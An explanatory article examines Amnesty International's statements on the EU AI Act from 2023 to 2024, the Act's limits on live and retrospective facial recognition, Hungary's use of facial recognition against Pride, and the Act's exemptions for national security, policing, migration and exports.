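# Amnesty International's criticism of the adopted EU AI Act

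## What did Amnesty say about the AI Act, and when?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. It forbids a short list of uses of AI, sets conditions for a longer list and leaves most AI systems alone. Amnesty International, the human rights organisation, campaigned for a stricter law while the EU was negotiating the text, and criticised the outcome in several statements in 2023 and 2024. Most of Amnesty's own comments came from Mher Hakobyan, its advocacy adviser on AI. Coalitions to which Amnesty belonged also published criticisms, which were more detailed and sometimes had different targets.

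### The law and its making

The Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. Most, such as spam filters, are classed as minimal-risk and carry no obligations, according to SCL's *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024), a notice from a society for technology lawyers. Some uses carry only transparency duties, such as clearly labelling deepfakes. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must assess and reduce risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Examples in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act: MEPs adopt landmark law* (2024) include systems for education, employment, healthcare and banking, and certain systems in policing and border management.

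The AI Act's top category is prohibited practices. These include social scoring, or rating people by their behaviour or characteristics in a way that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment. The Act also prohibits scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and crime prediction based solely on profiling a person.

The hardest arguments were about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The main example is facial recognition in public places. Identification is "real-time" or "live" when it happens as the camera films, and retrospective when police run recordings through the system after a significant delay. The Act bans live use by police in principle, with listed exceptions,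 and classifies retrospective use as high-risk.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, adopted its negotiating position in December 2022, and the elected Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. The three institutions then negotiated a common text. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the provisional deal to 9 December 2023, after three days of talks. Parliament approved the result on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council gave final approval on 21 May.

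The AI Act's rules apply in stages. AlgorithmWatch's *Upcoming Commission Guidelines on the AI Act Implementation* gives 2 February 2025 as the start date for the first set, which included the bans on prohibited practices and a few other provisions. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

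### What Amnesty had asked for

Amnesty called for a ban on the use, development, production, sale and export of facial recognition for identification, and it wanted the ban to apply to companies as well as states. A law can meet some of these demands and not others. A ban on use applies to a police force or a supermarket, a ban on development and sale applies to the manufacturer, and a ban on export applies to a European manufacturer whose customers are all abroad.

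For most of the campaign Amnesty worked in a coalition of civil society groups led by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, but it also made its own statements at the turning points. On 13 June 2023, the day before Parliament voted on its negotiating position, Amnesty International (2023) asked members to ban live and retrospective identification, systems that profile migrants and asylum seekers as threats, and forecasting tools that authorities use to stop people reaching a border. It also wanted to stop European companies from exporting systems that the EU would not allow at home. A parliamentary committee had already backed considerable protections on 11 May, and Hakobyan feared that the full chamber might undo them.

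Parliament kept most of them. Members adopted the position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*. The position included what EDRi, in *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), called a total ban on live facial recognition in public. Hakobyan welcomed that ban the same day in a statement from Amnesty International (2023), but said "this was not a wholesale victory". Parliament had left out the two bans that mattered most to migrants, on discriminatory risk assessment and on forecasting systems that help curtail border crossings. Amnesty still wanted the final law to cover development, sale and export.

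The June statement contains the reasoning behind everything Amnesty said later about facial recognition. Hakobyan argued that no technical or legal fix could make remote biometric identification compatible with human rights law, so the only real safeguard was a complete ban. On this view, even a narrow exception requiring a judge's approval is not a compromise, because it legalises something that should not exist. Hakobyan warned that legalising such systems would set "an alarming and far-reaching precedent", a concern Amnesty first raised here, six months before the deal on the Act, and repeated in its later criticism.

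Over the summer, a filter that technology companies had lobbied for became a new concern. It would let them judge for themselves whether a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses was really high-risk. The Commission's original proposal had no such filter, so every listed system would have had to meet the high-risk duties. In *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, a joint statement of 7 September 2023, Amnesty and 117 other organisations asked legislators to remove the filter, which would restore the Commission's original approach.

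Amnesty set out its demands in *EU: AI Act must ban dangerous, AI-powered technologies in historic law*, a statement issued before the October round of talks. With a coalition that by then had more than 155 members, it called for a ban, without exceptions, on live and retrospective facial recognition in all publicly accessible spaces, including border areas. It also wanted bans on social scoring, crime prediction and the profiling of asylum seekers. Its main European example was the Dutch tax authorities' use of an AI system to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims. Amnesty had documented in 2021 that the system profiled claimants by race and wrongly penalised thousands of parents, many of whom fell deep into debt.

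### The reaction to the deal of December 2023

On 5 December, four days before the deal, Amnesty published *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*, which addressed exports. In it, Hakobyan accused legislators of a "flagrant double-standard" for debating whether some technologies were too dangerous for Europeans while preparing to let companies sell the same technologies to everyone else.

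Amnesty's most quoted phrases come from its response to the deal, *EU: Bloc's decision to not ban public mass surveillance in AI Act*. In it, Hakobyan said that the Commission, the Council and the Parliament had "in effect greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance" in all 27 member states, setting "a devastating precedent globally". Hakobyan also called the lack of a full ban on facial recognition "a hugely missed opportunity", but did not apply the phrase to the Act as a whole.

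Hakobyan criticized Parliament most harshly, as it had given up its unconditional ban on live facial recognition under pressure from member states. Supporters of the compromise replied that the text allowed only limited use, with safeguards. Amnesty answered that its own research in New York City, Hyderabad and the Occupied Palestinian Territories proved that no safeguards could prevent the harm facial recognition causes. The research is good evidence that facial recognition has done harm in those places, but weaker evidence that safeguards cannot prevent it, because none of the three is in the EU or subject to the conditions the negotiators had just written.

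The statement also objected that European firms could keep exporting systems that would be illegal in the EU, including ones for social scoring, which Hakobyan now called "a dangerous double standard". It mentioned migrants only in the background note and did not mention national security. Amnesty was responding to a political agreement and could not yet check a final text, because weeks of technical drafting remained.

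At the start of 2024, Nolan, Maryam and Kleinman of Amnesty's technology team took a milder tone in *The Urgent but Difficult Task of Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the deal went some way towards protecting people but fell short in crucial areas, above all for the most marginalised. They advised other countries to leave out any exemption for national security or law enforcement. They also argued that testing a system for bias or accuracy cannot replace a ban, since some uses would violate rights even if the technology worked perfectly.

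### The statements of March and April 2024

When Parliament passed the law on 13 March 2024, Amnesty responded with *EU: Artificial Intelligence rulebook fails to stop proliferation of abusive technologies*. Hakobyan conceded that the world's first rules on AI were "a milestone" but said that the EU and its member states had put the interests of industry and law enforcement agencies before people and their rights. According to Hakobyan, the Act gave only limited protection to people affected by AI. It did not ban "the reckless use and export of draconian AI technologies", it failed to protect migrants, refugees and asylum seekers equally, and its provisions on accountability and transparency were too weak. Hakobyan advised governments outside the EU to learn from the bloc's failure, resist the same lobbies and pass binding laws of their own.

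In the March statement, Amnesty did not use the words "missed opportunity" or "precedent", or mention national security. It also did not name facial recognition, which had dominated the December text. It did move the complaint about migrants from the background note into the main text. The March statement is the one to quote for Amnesty's view of the adopted Act, because the December statement was about the provisional deal.

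The phrase "dangerous precedent" comes instead from *A dangerous precedent* (2024), a statement on the same vote by the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which formed in February 2023 to press for protection of migrants and racialised people in the AI Act. Amnesty, fourteen other organisations and three academics wrote and signed the statement collectively. They were referring to a separate and looser set of rules for police, migration and national security authorities, whereas Amnesty's phrase in December was about public surveillance. The signatories granted that the Act "takes positive steps in other areas". Common Dreams, an American news site, quoted both texts in its report on the vote and correctly credited the phrase to the coalition.

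Three weeks later, the EDRi-led coalition compared the law with its demands point by point. Amnesty's EU office published the result on 3 April 2024 as *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights*, with Hakobyan among eleven named contributors. The analysis was based on the law's actual wording, in the text of 6 March. It describes "many missed opportunities" to protect privacy, equality, the presumption of innocence and other rights, a broader criticism than the single missed opportunity of December. It uses the word "precedent" three times, about bans with so many gaps that they make some surveillance look legitimate, about the treatment of migrants, and about the exemption for national security. The law also kept the company filter that Amnesty had opposed in September.

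The April analysis is also the fullest account of what the campaigners thought they had won:

- High-risk systems must be accessible to people with disabilities. The coalition had asked for this, and wanted the same duty for systems of lower risk.
- Public authorities that use a high-risk system must enter that use in an EU database. Earlier drafts had put the duty to register only on providers, the bodies that develop a system and put it on the market. The coalition took credit for extending it to deployers, the bodies that use one. Private deployers escaped, and police and migration authorities register in a section closed to the public.
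- Some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, in which they set out how a system may harm people's rights. The contributors said they had convinced the institutions of the need for it. They doubted that it would prevent much, because deployers must list the risks but need not judge whether those risks are acceptable, and because negotiators had dropped the duty to consult outside groups at a late stage.
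- People can complain to a supervisory authority and ask for an explanation of certain decisions. Public interest organisations did not get the right to complain on their own initiative.
- Predictive policing, live facial recognition, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition are partly banned, which the coalition called "an important signal" in spite of the gaps.
- Providers of large general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must document how much energy the models consume. The Commission's first draft had contained nothing on the environment.

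These are real changes to the law, and several of them address the complaint about accountability and transparency that Amnesty had made in March. Hakobyan said then that the Act "lacks proper accountability and transparency provisions", but contributed to this list three weeks later. The two are hard to reconcile unless Hakobyan meant that the provisions existed but were inadequate. The April text supports that reading, since nearly every gain in it comes with a reservation.

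Amnesty had opposed the AI Act's national security exemption since before the deal, though it left this objection out of both its reactions to the Act. On 11 April 2024 it submitted its *Recommendations to the Parliamentary Assembly and Committee of Ministers* (2024) to the Council of Europe, a separate organisation that was drafting its own treaty on AI. In the submission, Amnesty recalled that civil society groups, itself included, had "strongly opposed" the exemption, and cited a joint letter of October 2022.

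### The Council's vote and entry into force

Amnesty seems to have issued no separate statement when the Council approved the Act on 21 May 2024 or when the Act entered into force on 1 August. Brussels Signal's report on the vote, *European Council unanimously approves Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), described Amnesty as a vocal critic but quoted only Hakobyan's words of 13 March. In August, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, one of Amnesty's partners, wrote in *EU: Modest step taken as AI law comes into effect* (2024) that it and its coalition partners were disappointed, but that the Act "contains several avenues for positive change".

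## Does the Act fail to ban mass facial recognition?

The Act's ban on live facial recognition, in Article 5(1)(h), leaves most other uses of the technology legal. It covers only the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Amnesty wanted a ban with none of these limits.

### What the ban covers

According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of Article 5, companies may still put live facial recognition systems on the market under the high-risk rules. The ban also does not cover a supermarket that scans customers for its own purposes, although the EU's general data protection law restricts what the shop may do with their facial data.

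Publicly accessible spaces include shops, stadiums, stations, squares and ticketed concerts, whoever owns them, but not workplaces that control who comes in, or websites. The ban also covers only remote identification, so it does not apply to a passport gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport. A police body camera that can identify people counts as remote if the officer indiscriminately films a demonstration of hundreds of people.

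Police may use live identification in three situations, and only where it is strictly necessary:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify the suspect in a crime listed in Annex II of the Act, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

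Before police can use live identification, their member state must pass a law allowing it for one or more of these purposes. The police must then assess its effect on fundamental rights and register the system in the EU database. Each use needs prior approval from a court or an independent administrative authority. In an emergency the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if approval is refused they must stop and delete the data. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and they must notify the national regulators of each use.

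These conditions limit whom the police may look for, but not whom the cameras scan. To find one abducted child in a railway station, the system has to measure the face of every passer-by and compare it with the child's. Supporters of the Act can call this a targeted search, and Amnesty can call it mass surveillance, without disagreeing about how it works.

### Where live use ends

The Act regulates retrospective identification less strictly than live identification. Under Article 26(10), police who search recordings for a suspect or a convicted person need approval from a judicial or administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need approval to identify a possible suspect for the first time if they rely on objective facts linked to the offence. They may not run untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. The offence can be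 minor, whereas live searches for suspects require a serious crime. The AI Omnibus postponed Article 26(10), along with the other high-risk duties, until December 2027. Until then, the main limits on retrospective identification come from national law and the EU's data protection rules for police.

The Act's preamble justifies stricter treatment of live scanning on the grounds that it affects large numbers of people, can make them feel constantly watched, may discourage them from demonstrating, and leaves little time to check or correct a match. Only the lack of time is specific to live scanning. A demonstrator who notices a camera cannot know whether the police will search the footage now or next week, and has the same reason to stay at home either way.

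Much therefore depends on how long police must wait before a search stops being live. The Act counts a search after a short delay as live, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it doesn't say how long a short delay can be. The EDRi-led coalition asked the European Commission to count every search as live until 24 hours had passed. The Commission adopted a looser test, under which a search is no longer live if the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. In the Commission's example, a system that screens everyone entering a concert is live. If something happens at the concert and police search the entrance footage afterwards to find the culprit, the search is retrospective.

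A march is harder to classify. Suppose that police film one from two o'clock until six:

| What the police do | Commission's test | Coalition's 24-hour test |
|---|---|---|
| Match faces as people walk past | Live | Live |
| Search at half past three for someone filmed at three, who is still marching a kilometre away | Unclear | Live |
| Search the footage at eight, when everyone has gone home | Retrospective | Live |
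| Search the footage two days later | Retrospective | Retrospective |

The second case is unclear because "the place" could mean the whole march or only the street corner with the camera, which a marcher leaves within a minute. The Commission wants authorities to decide case by case. It adds that the ban may apply, depending on the circumstances, when an officer secretly photographs someone with a phone and immediately searches a database. The coalition's test would have been cruder, but police and marchers could have applied it by checking how much time had passed.

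### Does the Act legalise live facial recognition?

In response to Amnesty, the law's negotiators said the Act bans live facial recognition by default and restricts the uses it still allows. But the coalition argued that the Act legalises some live uses for the first time by writing exceptions into EU law.

The negotiators have the stronger legal case. The Act does not itself authorise any police force to process faces, and a member state may refuse all three exceptions. Before the Act, a government could pass its own law allowing live identification, subject to EU data protection rules and fundamental rights. The Act removed that option except for uses covered by the three exceptions.

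The coalition has a stronger point about politics. A government that wants live facial recognition can now say the EU has already judged it acceptable. Sweden's government proposed a law in 2025 to let its police use live facial recognition within the Act's limits. It might have proposed this without the Act, but the complete ban that Amnesty wanted would have ruled it out. "Legalises" is still too strong a word for the Act's exceptions, which let national parliaments decide whether to allow the technology.

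### Amnesty's evidence on safeguards

Amnesty International based its claim that no safeguards can prevent the harm on research that included three places:

- In New York, Amnesty and its volunteers mapped the city's surveillance cameras. In the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens they found more cameras in areas where more of the residents were not white. The police had used facial recognition in thousands of cases.
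- In Hyderabad, Amnesty and its partners estimated that cameras watched more than half the area of two neighbourhoods they surveyed. The authorities were building a control centre that could connect cameras across the city.
- In Hebron, in the occupied West Bank, Amnesty documented a system called Red Wolf at Israeli military checkpoints. It scans Palestinians' faces, adds them to a database without their consent and helps to determine who may pass.

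The three cases are not equally relevant to Europe. New York's police mostly compare images from recordings with photographs they already hold, so that case is more relevant to retrospective identification, which the Act leaves legal, than to the exceptions for live use. Hebron is the most extreme case, but it is the least comparable because the Act does not apply to military systems. The Hyderabad research is mainly about what a city's cameras could do once the authorities connected them.

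None of these places required a judge to approve each live search, so the research better supports the narrower argument that once a state has the cameras, the software and a database of faces, a government can widen their use by changing a few lines of law. Hungary did this in March 2025, six weeks after the EU's ban took effect.

### Hungary's laws against Pride

On 18 March 2025 the Hungarian parliament changed the rules on public assemblies. *Hungary* (Wahl, 2025), a chronology of the country's rule-of-law disputes, reports that police could now ban events that depicted or promoted homosexuality or gender change to people under 18, a test taken from a 2021 child protection law. Anyone who attended a banned event risked a fine of up to €500, and police could use facial recognition against people suspected of any petty offence, including attendance. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025),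 a human rights group, complained that parliament had rushed some of the changes through in a single day.

Before March 2025, Hungarian police could use facial recognition for petty offences only if the offence carried a custodial sentence, as EDRi's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* explains. The wider power they gained then was not limited to offences connected with Pride. Euronews (2025) cited Hungarian media reports that it might extend to traffic offences and littering.

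The government presented the restrictions as child protection. Sándor Palace, the office of the Hungarian president, said they were meant to shield children from unsolicited influences on their moral and emotional development. János Bóka, the minister for EU affairs, denied that Hungary had banned Pride. Neither argument answers the objection under the AI Act, which has no exception for protecting children from ideas.

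Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the Act through the European Parliament, thought the Hungarian plan breached it. The Commission was more cautious. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reports that a spokesperson said the plan's legality would depend on whether the police used the technology live or retrospectively.

That was the right distinction under the Act, but applying it required technical details that the public did not have. Police send an image to a system that searches a state database for matches. If they do this while people are marching, the use is probably live, and none of the exceptions could justify it, because attending a banned march is not a serious crime under Annex II. If they wait until people have gone home, Article 5 does not apply.

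Four organisations, including EDRi and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, argued in EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary* that the system fell under the ban on live use because police could film people, identify them automatically and investigate them on the spot. A second possible defence was that the Act defines law enforcement by reference to criminal offences, and a petty offence is not a crime. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) rejected that defence in its *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025), arguing that calling attendance an infraction did not exempt Hungary from EU law. The objection is serious because EU courts look beyond national labels to the nature of an offence and its penalty, but no court has applied that reasoning to this law.

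On 24 June 2025, four days before Budapest Pride, 47 organisations asked the Commission to open an infringement procedure against Hungary, which can lead to a case before the EU's Court of Justice. Their letter, published by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, called the Hungarian law the first known violation of the Act's prohibitions. It also complained of the Commission's "lack of response and action" and asked it to obtain the technical details from Hungary, because freedom of information requests had failed to produce them. Amnesty did not sign the letter, though several of its coalition partners did. ECNL and two other groups repeated the request on 30 September, after police had banned Pride in Pécs. They also wanted the Court to suspend the law while it considered the case.

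Both marches took place anyway. The organisers estimated that 100,000 to 200,000 people came to Budapest Pride on 28 June, and later estimates were higher. According to Wahl, the police announced that they would not act against participants, but in December they recommended charges against Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony. Amnesty's annual report, *The State of the World's Human Rights; Hungary 2025*, describes record attendance at both marches and no police interference, and says that the Supreme Court upheld every ban that organisers challenged. However, ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026) records the court quashing a police decision on 31 May 2025.

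It is uncertain whether the police identified any marchers. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reports sightings of facial recognition vans at both events, but these do not prove that anyone searched a database. The same page, written after Hungary's change of government in 2026, describes the use of facial recognition there as still "unchallenged". By then, the Commission had had more than a year to act on the first requests.

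The Hungarian case is better evidence for Amnesty's criticism than its research abroad, because it happened under the Act. The Act treats live and retrospective facial recognition differently, which gave the Commission a reason to wait for facts that only the Hungarian police had. A ban on both would have removed that reason. But if the campaigners are right about the system, Hungary broke a ban that already existed, and a wider ban would also have depended on the Commission to enforce it.

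### Hungary after the change of government

Voters removed Viktor Orbán's government in April 2026, and Péter Magyar became prime minister. The same month, the Court of Justice ruled that the child protection law's restrictions on content about homosexuality and gender change violated EU law. The ruling weakened the basis for banning Pride, but it did not settle the dispute about facial recognition, because the case dated from 2022, before the AI Act existed.

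Vatai (2026) pointed out in *Számítunk pár fős ellentüntetésre* that police accepted the notice for the 2026 march under the same law they had used to ban the march a year earlier. Amnesty's Hungarian branch and five other organisations proposed repealing the rules against Pride and returning the facial recognition law to its earlier wording, as HVG reported in *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). A public consultation would then consider which offences were serious enough to justify the technology. Until the consultation ended, the draft published by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026) would allow automated searches no broader than the earlier law allowed.

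This demand was more modest than Amnesty's usual one. The earlier law still allowed facial recognition, and a consultation about the seriousness of offences implies that some use may be justified. The Hungarian branch may have seen this as a first step that a new government could take quickly, but the demand is still hard to reconcile with Amnesty's position that no safeguards can make the technology acceptable.

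Hungary's parliament removed the "propaganda" restrictions from the child protection law on 13 October 2026. Meduza's *Hungary's parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ 'propaganda' restrictions* (2026) reports that rights advocates welcomed the vote and asked for a review of other discriminatory laws. According to Robson's *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures* (2026), the authorities had by then dropped proceedings against the organisers of the 2025 Budapest march, and the 2026 march had taken place without restrictions.

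The October vote should leave little of the Pride ban to enforce, since the assembly law refers to wording that parliament deleted. The facial recognition power is separate, because it covers every petty offence, and neither report of the vote mentions any change to it. Unless parliament has repealed that power separately, Hungarian police may still use facial recognition to find someone suspected of littering.

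## What does the Act leave out on national security, policing, migration and exports?

The AI Act does not cover national security work. Police and migration authorities are subject to it, but on easier terms. Hungary's police therefore had to follow the Act when they prepared for Budapest Pride, while an intelligence agency using the same software for national security would not have had to. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition described all three kinds of authority as "explicitly exempted from the most important rules and safeguards", but "exempted" fits national security better than the other two. The Act also does not cover exports from Europe, because it regulates sales and use inside the EU.

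### National security

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that companies or authorities sell, supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion therefore covers a contractor working for an intelligence agency as well as the agency itself.

The word "exclusively" restricts sellers more than users. Three situations, based on the European Commission's guidelines, show how it works:

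- A company offers a facial recognition system to both police forces and intelligence agencies. It must comply with the Act, because policing is one of the system's purposes.
- An intelligence agency uses live facial recognition to gather intelligence. The Act does not apply to this use, even if the agency bought the system from that same company.
- A security service lends its own system to the police for a week. The Act applies for that week, and the police must make sure that the system complies.

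Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar, expects the exemption to matter less in practice than critics fear. She writes in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that security agencies often lack the money and staff to build their own systems, so they depend on companies that also have other customers. To escape the Act, such a company would have to develop a separate version for security agencies alone, which might not be profitable. This is a good argument about the duties on manufacturers, such as testing and documentation. It does not apply to live facial recognition, because the Act bans only its use, and a security agency's use is outside the Act whatever product it buys.

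The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition also warned that governments could exempt "any activity they deem relevant" to national security, including migration control and policing. The exemption is narrower than that, because the EU's Court of Justice has defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for instance against terrorism that could seriously destabilise a country. Road safety and the running of the courts do not qualify. According to the Commission, police work always falls under the Act, even when it aims to prevent threats to public security. A government therefore cannot lawfully exempt ordinary policing or border checks by calling them national security.

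But some operations fit both descriptions. Suppose a government expects a bomb attack at a railway station. The Act requires approval from a court or an independent authority if the police scan faces to find the suspect, but it requires nothing if the intelligence service scans the same faces to protect national security. Article 2(3) sets up no procedure for checking which description is correct, and the EDRi-led coalition raised this in the analysis that Amnesty International published in April 2024. Vogiatzoglou cites the scandal over the Pegasus spyware as an example of governments invoking national security to avoid EU oversight.

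The coalition also argued that the exemption was unlawful. It relied on earlier rulings of the Court of Justice, which Vogiatzoglou explains through *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about national measures that placed duties on private companies in the name of national security. The Court held that EU law applied to those measures and excluded only activities the state carries out itself. Article 2(3) does not make this distinction and exempts private companies too. Vogiatzoglou concludes that it "arguably" contradicts the case law. The coalition stated this as a certainty, although it accepted that national security could justify exceptions assessed case by case.

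The Act's preamble justifies the exemption by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of the member states. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court was deciding how far an existing EU privacy law reached. It stopped governments from using national security to escape that law, but it did not require the EU to regulate security services in every new law. The coalition's case is therefore stronger as a criticism of policy than as a claim that the exemption is illegal.

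Under the case law, EU data protection law can still apply when a security service works with personal data that a telephone company or the police collected, even though the AI Act does not. All member states are also parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exclusion for national security. The coalition's description of national security as "a largely digital rights-free zone" was therefore too strong. But people do lose the Act's own protections, including the assessment of a system's effect on their rights and the requirement to test it for discrimination.

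### Policing and migration

Police forces, border guards and asylum authorities fall under the Act, as do Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies. The Act's bans apply to them, and many of their systems count as high-risk. But the text that the European Parliament and the Council adopted relaxes several rules for them:

| Subject | General rule | Special rule |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a high-risk system | Public authorities and providers make an entry that anyone can read | Police and migration authorities, and their suppliers, make a shorter entry in a closed section |
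| Using a system before anyone has checked that it meets the high-risk requirements | Only with a regulator's permission, for exceptional reasons | In an emergency, police may start first and request permission afterwards |
| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | The deployer must tell the people exposed to it | No need to tell them if the law permits the use to detect, prevent or investigate crime |

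The Act may be stricter in one respect when the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority. When a biometric system needs an outside assessment, the provider can normally choose the certification body, but for these customers a public regulator does the assessment.

Only the Commission and certain national regulators can read the closed section of the EU database, so journalists and campaigners cannot use the database to find out which police forces have bought a system. The closed section also contains less information about each system than the public section does. Providers do not have to describe the data a system uses or how it works, and deployers leave out the summaries of their impact assessments.

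The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition went further and wrote that it would be "impossible" for affected people to know where authorities use AI. That is not quite right, because once the high-risk duties apply, Article 26(11) will require an authority to tell people if a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them. A visa applicant should therefore learn that AI played a part in the decision, but a researcher will not be able to find out from the database how many visa offices use the system. For police, the duty to inform people comes from data protection law, which allows more secrecy.

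The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, so border guards may still use software that is claimed to detect from a traveller's face whether they are lying. The Act treats these systems as high-risk. The coalition pointed out that such lie detectors had already been tried. Their use at borders is one of the campaigners' strongest points, because the Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and pupils. An asylum seeker facing a border guard has even less power, and more to lose from a wrong result.

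The Act's preamble also says that publicly accessible spaces do not include border control areas. The ban on live facial recognition therefore covers an airport's departure hall but not the queue for passport control. Amnesty had wanted the ban to cover that queue too. The ban also applies only to law enforcement. Where staying in a country without a permit is not a crime, a search for undocumented migrants might therefore fall outside the ban, even in a railway station, although data protection law would still apply.

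#### Which migration tools are high-risk?

Both coalitions complained that the list of high-risk systems left out many tools used on migrants, including biometric identification, fingerprint scanners and forecasting tools. They were only partly right about the first two. The recital on migration reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* covers systems for "detecting, recognising or identifying" people, and leaves out only the verification of travel documents. An AI system that searches a database to identify a scanned fingerprint therefore seems to be high-risk, while one that compares a traveller's fingerprint with the copy in their passport is not.

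Forecasting tools are a gap in the Act. A program that predicts where migrants' boats will set out next week does not assess any individual, so it does not fit the categories on the list. A coastguard could use the forecast to rescue people or to turn them back. *Recital 60*, part of the Act's preamble, rules out using AI to get around the Refugee Convention or to infringe non-refoulement, which forbids sending people back to a place where they face persecution. The preamble is not binding in itself, but refugee law is, so pushbacks that break that law remain illegal. Amnesty also wanted to ban the tools that make them easier.

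#### The databases given until 2030

The AI components of the EU's large migration and security databases do not have to comply with the Act until 31 December 2030. These databases include Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, and the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards use to look up wanted or missing people. A third, ETIAS, is for screening travellers who do not need a visa.

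The coalitions were right about the date, but the delay is less unusual than it sounds. The delay covers only components in service before August 2027, and the bans in Article 5 already apply to them. Other public authorities have until 2 August 2030, only five months earlier, to make their existing high-risk systems comply. Private companies can keep using older systems indefinitely unless the design changes significantly.

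#### What has changed since 2024

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published in July, did not change the list of high-risk uses, the secrecy of the closed section or Article 2(3). It postponed the high-risk duties and also weakened scrutiny of police and migration systems in two smaller ways.

Companies that supply police and migration authorities must register a system even if they use the Act's filter to declare that it is not high-risk, but they do so in the closed section of the EU database and without giving their reasons. The April 2024 analysis suggested that they would not have to register such systems. The entry used to include the member states where the system was on the market, but the Omnibus removed that information, so a regulator can no longer tell from the entry whether the system is on sale in their country.

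Under the second change, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights must request documents that the Act requires through the market surveillance authority. This is the national regulator that enforces the Act. Amnesty and eight other organisations objected in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that this could delay access, especially to documents about police and migration systems. Under the Omnibus, the rights authorities can still request information directly where other laws allow it.

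The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators were therefore willing to extend Article 5, but they left emotion recognition in policing and migration legal.

### Exports

The Act bans placing a social scoring system on the market, putting it into service or using it, but these terms have a geographical limit. Placing on the market means first making a system available "on the Union market", and putting into service means supplying it for first use in the EU.

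Suppose a company in Milan builds a social scoring system and sells it only to a government in Asia. The company does not break the Act's ban, because it has not placed the system on the EU market, the first use takes place abroad, and it does not use the system itself. Building the system does not break the Act either, because the Act excludes research and development before a system reaches the market. The foreign government would come under the Act only if someone used the system's results in the EU. But an Asian company that sold the same system to the city of Milan would break the ban.

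Hakobyan's phrase "double standard" describes this case accurately. It fits live facial recognition less well, because European companies may sell those systems in the EU as well as abroad. But from December 2027, new facial recognition systems sold in the EU will have to meet the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, while systems made only for export will not.

#### Amnesty's evidence

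As evidence on exports, Amnesty International wrote in December 2023 that China had used surveillance systems from French, Swedish and Dutch companies in programmes targeting Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups. It also wrote that Israeli police in occupied East Jerusalem had used cameras from a Dutch company.

In 2020, Amnesty reported that the French company Morpho, now Idemia, had won a contract to supply facial recognition to the Shanghai police. It also reported that Axis Communications of Sweden had sold surveillance cameras for use by Chinese authorities, and that Noldus of the Netherlands had sold software that reads emotions from faces.

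These cases show that European companies have supplied surveillance equipment to authorities with poor human rights records. They are weaker evidence of a double standard, because none clearly involves a product that companies may not sell inside the EU. Companies may legally sell facial recognition and emotion recognition to police in the EU, and an ordinary camera is not an AI system. Extending the Act's bans to exports would probably have stopped none of these sales. The full ban on facial recognition that Amnesty demands, which would include exports, would have stopped the sale to Shanghai.

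#### Attempts to close the gap

The EDRi-led coalition asked the Commission to use its guidelines on prohibited practices to extend the bans to exports. The guidelines instead repeat the legal definition, and all their examples of companies supplying a system involve customers in the EU. The Commission had little choice, since non-binding guidelines cannot remove the words "on the Union market" from a law. The Omnibus could have changed the definition but did not. In their June 2026 paper, the nine organisations complained that companies could still profit from rights violations abroad.

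The EU controls some of these exports through a separate law, the Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, which covers goods with both civilian and military or security uses. Companies need a licence to export the items on its list. They may also need one for an unlisted cyber-surveillance item if their government warns them that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. A company that knows of such a purpose must tell its government, which decides whether to require a licence.

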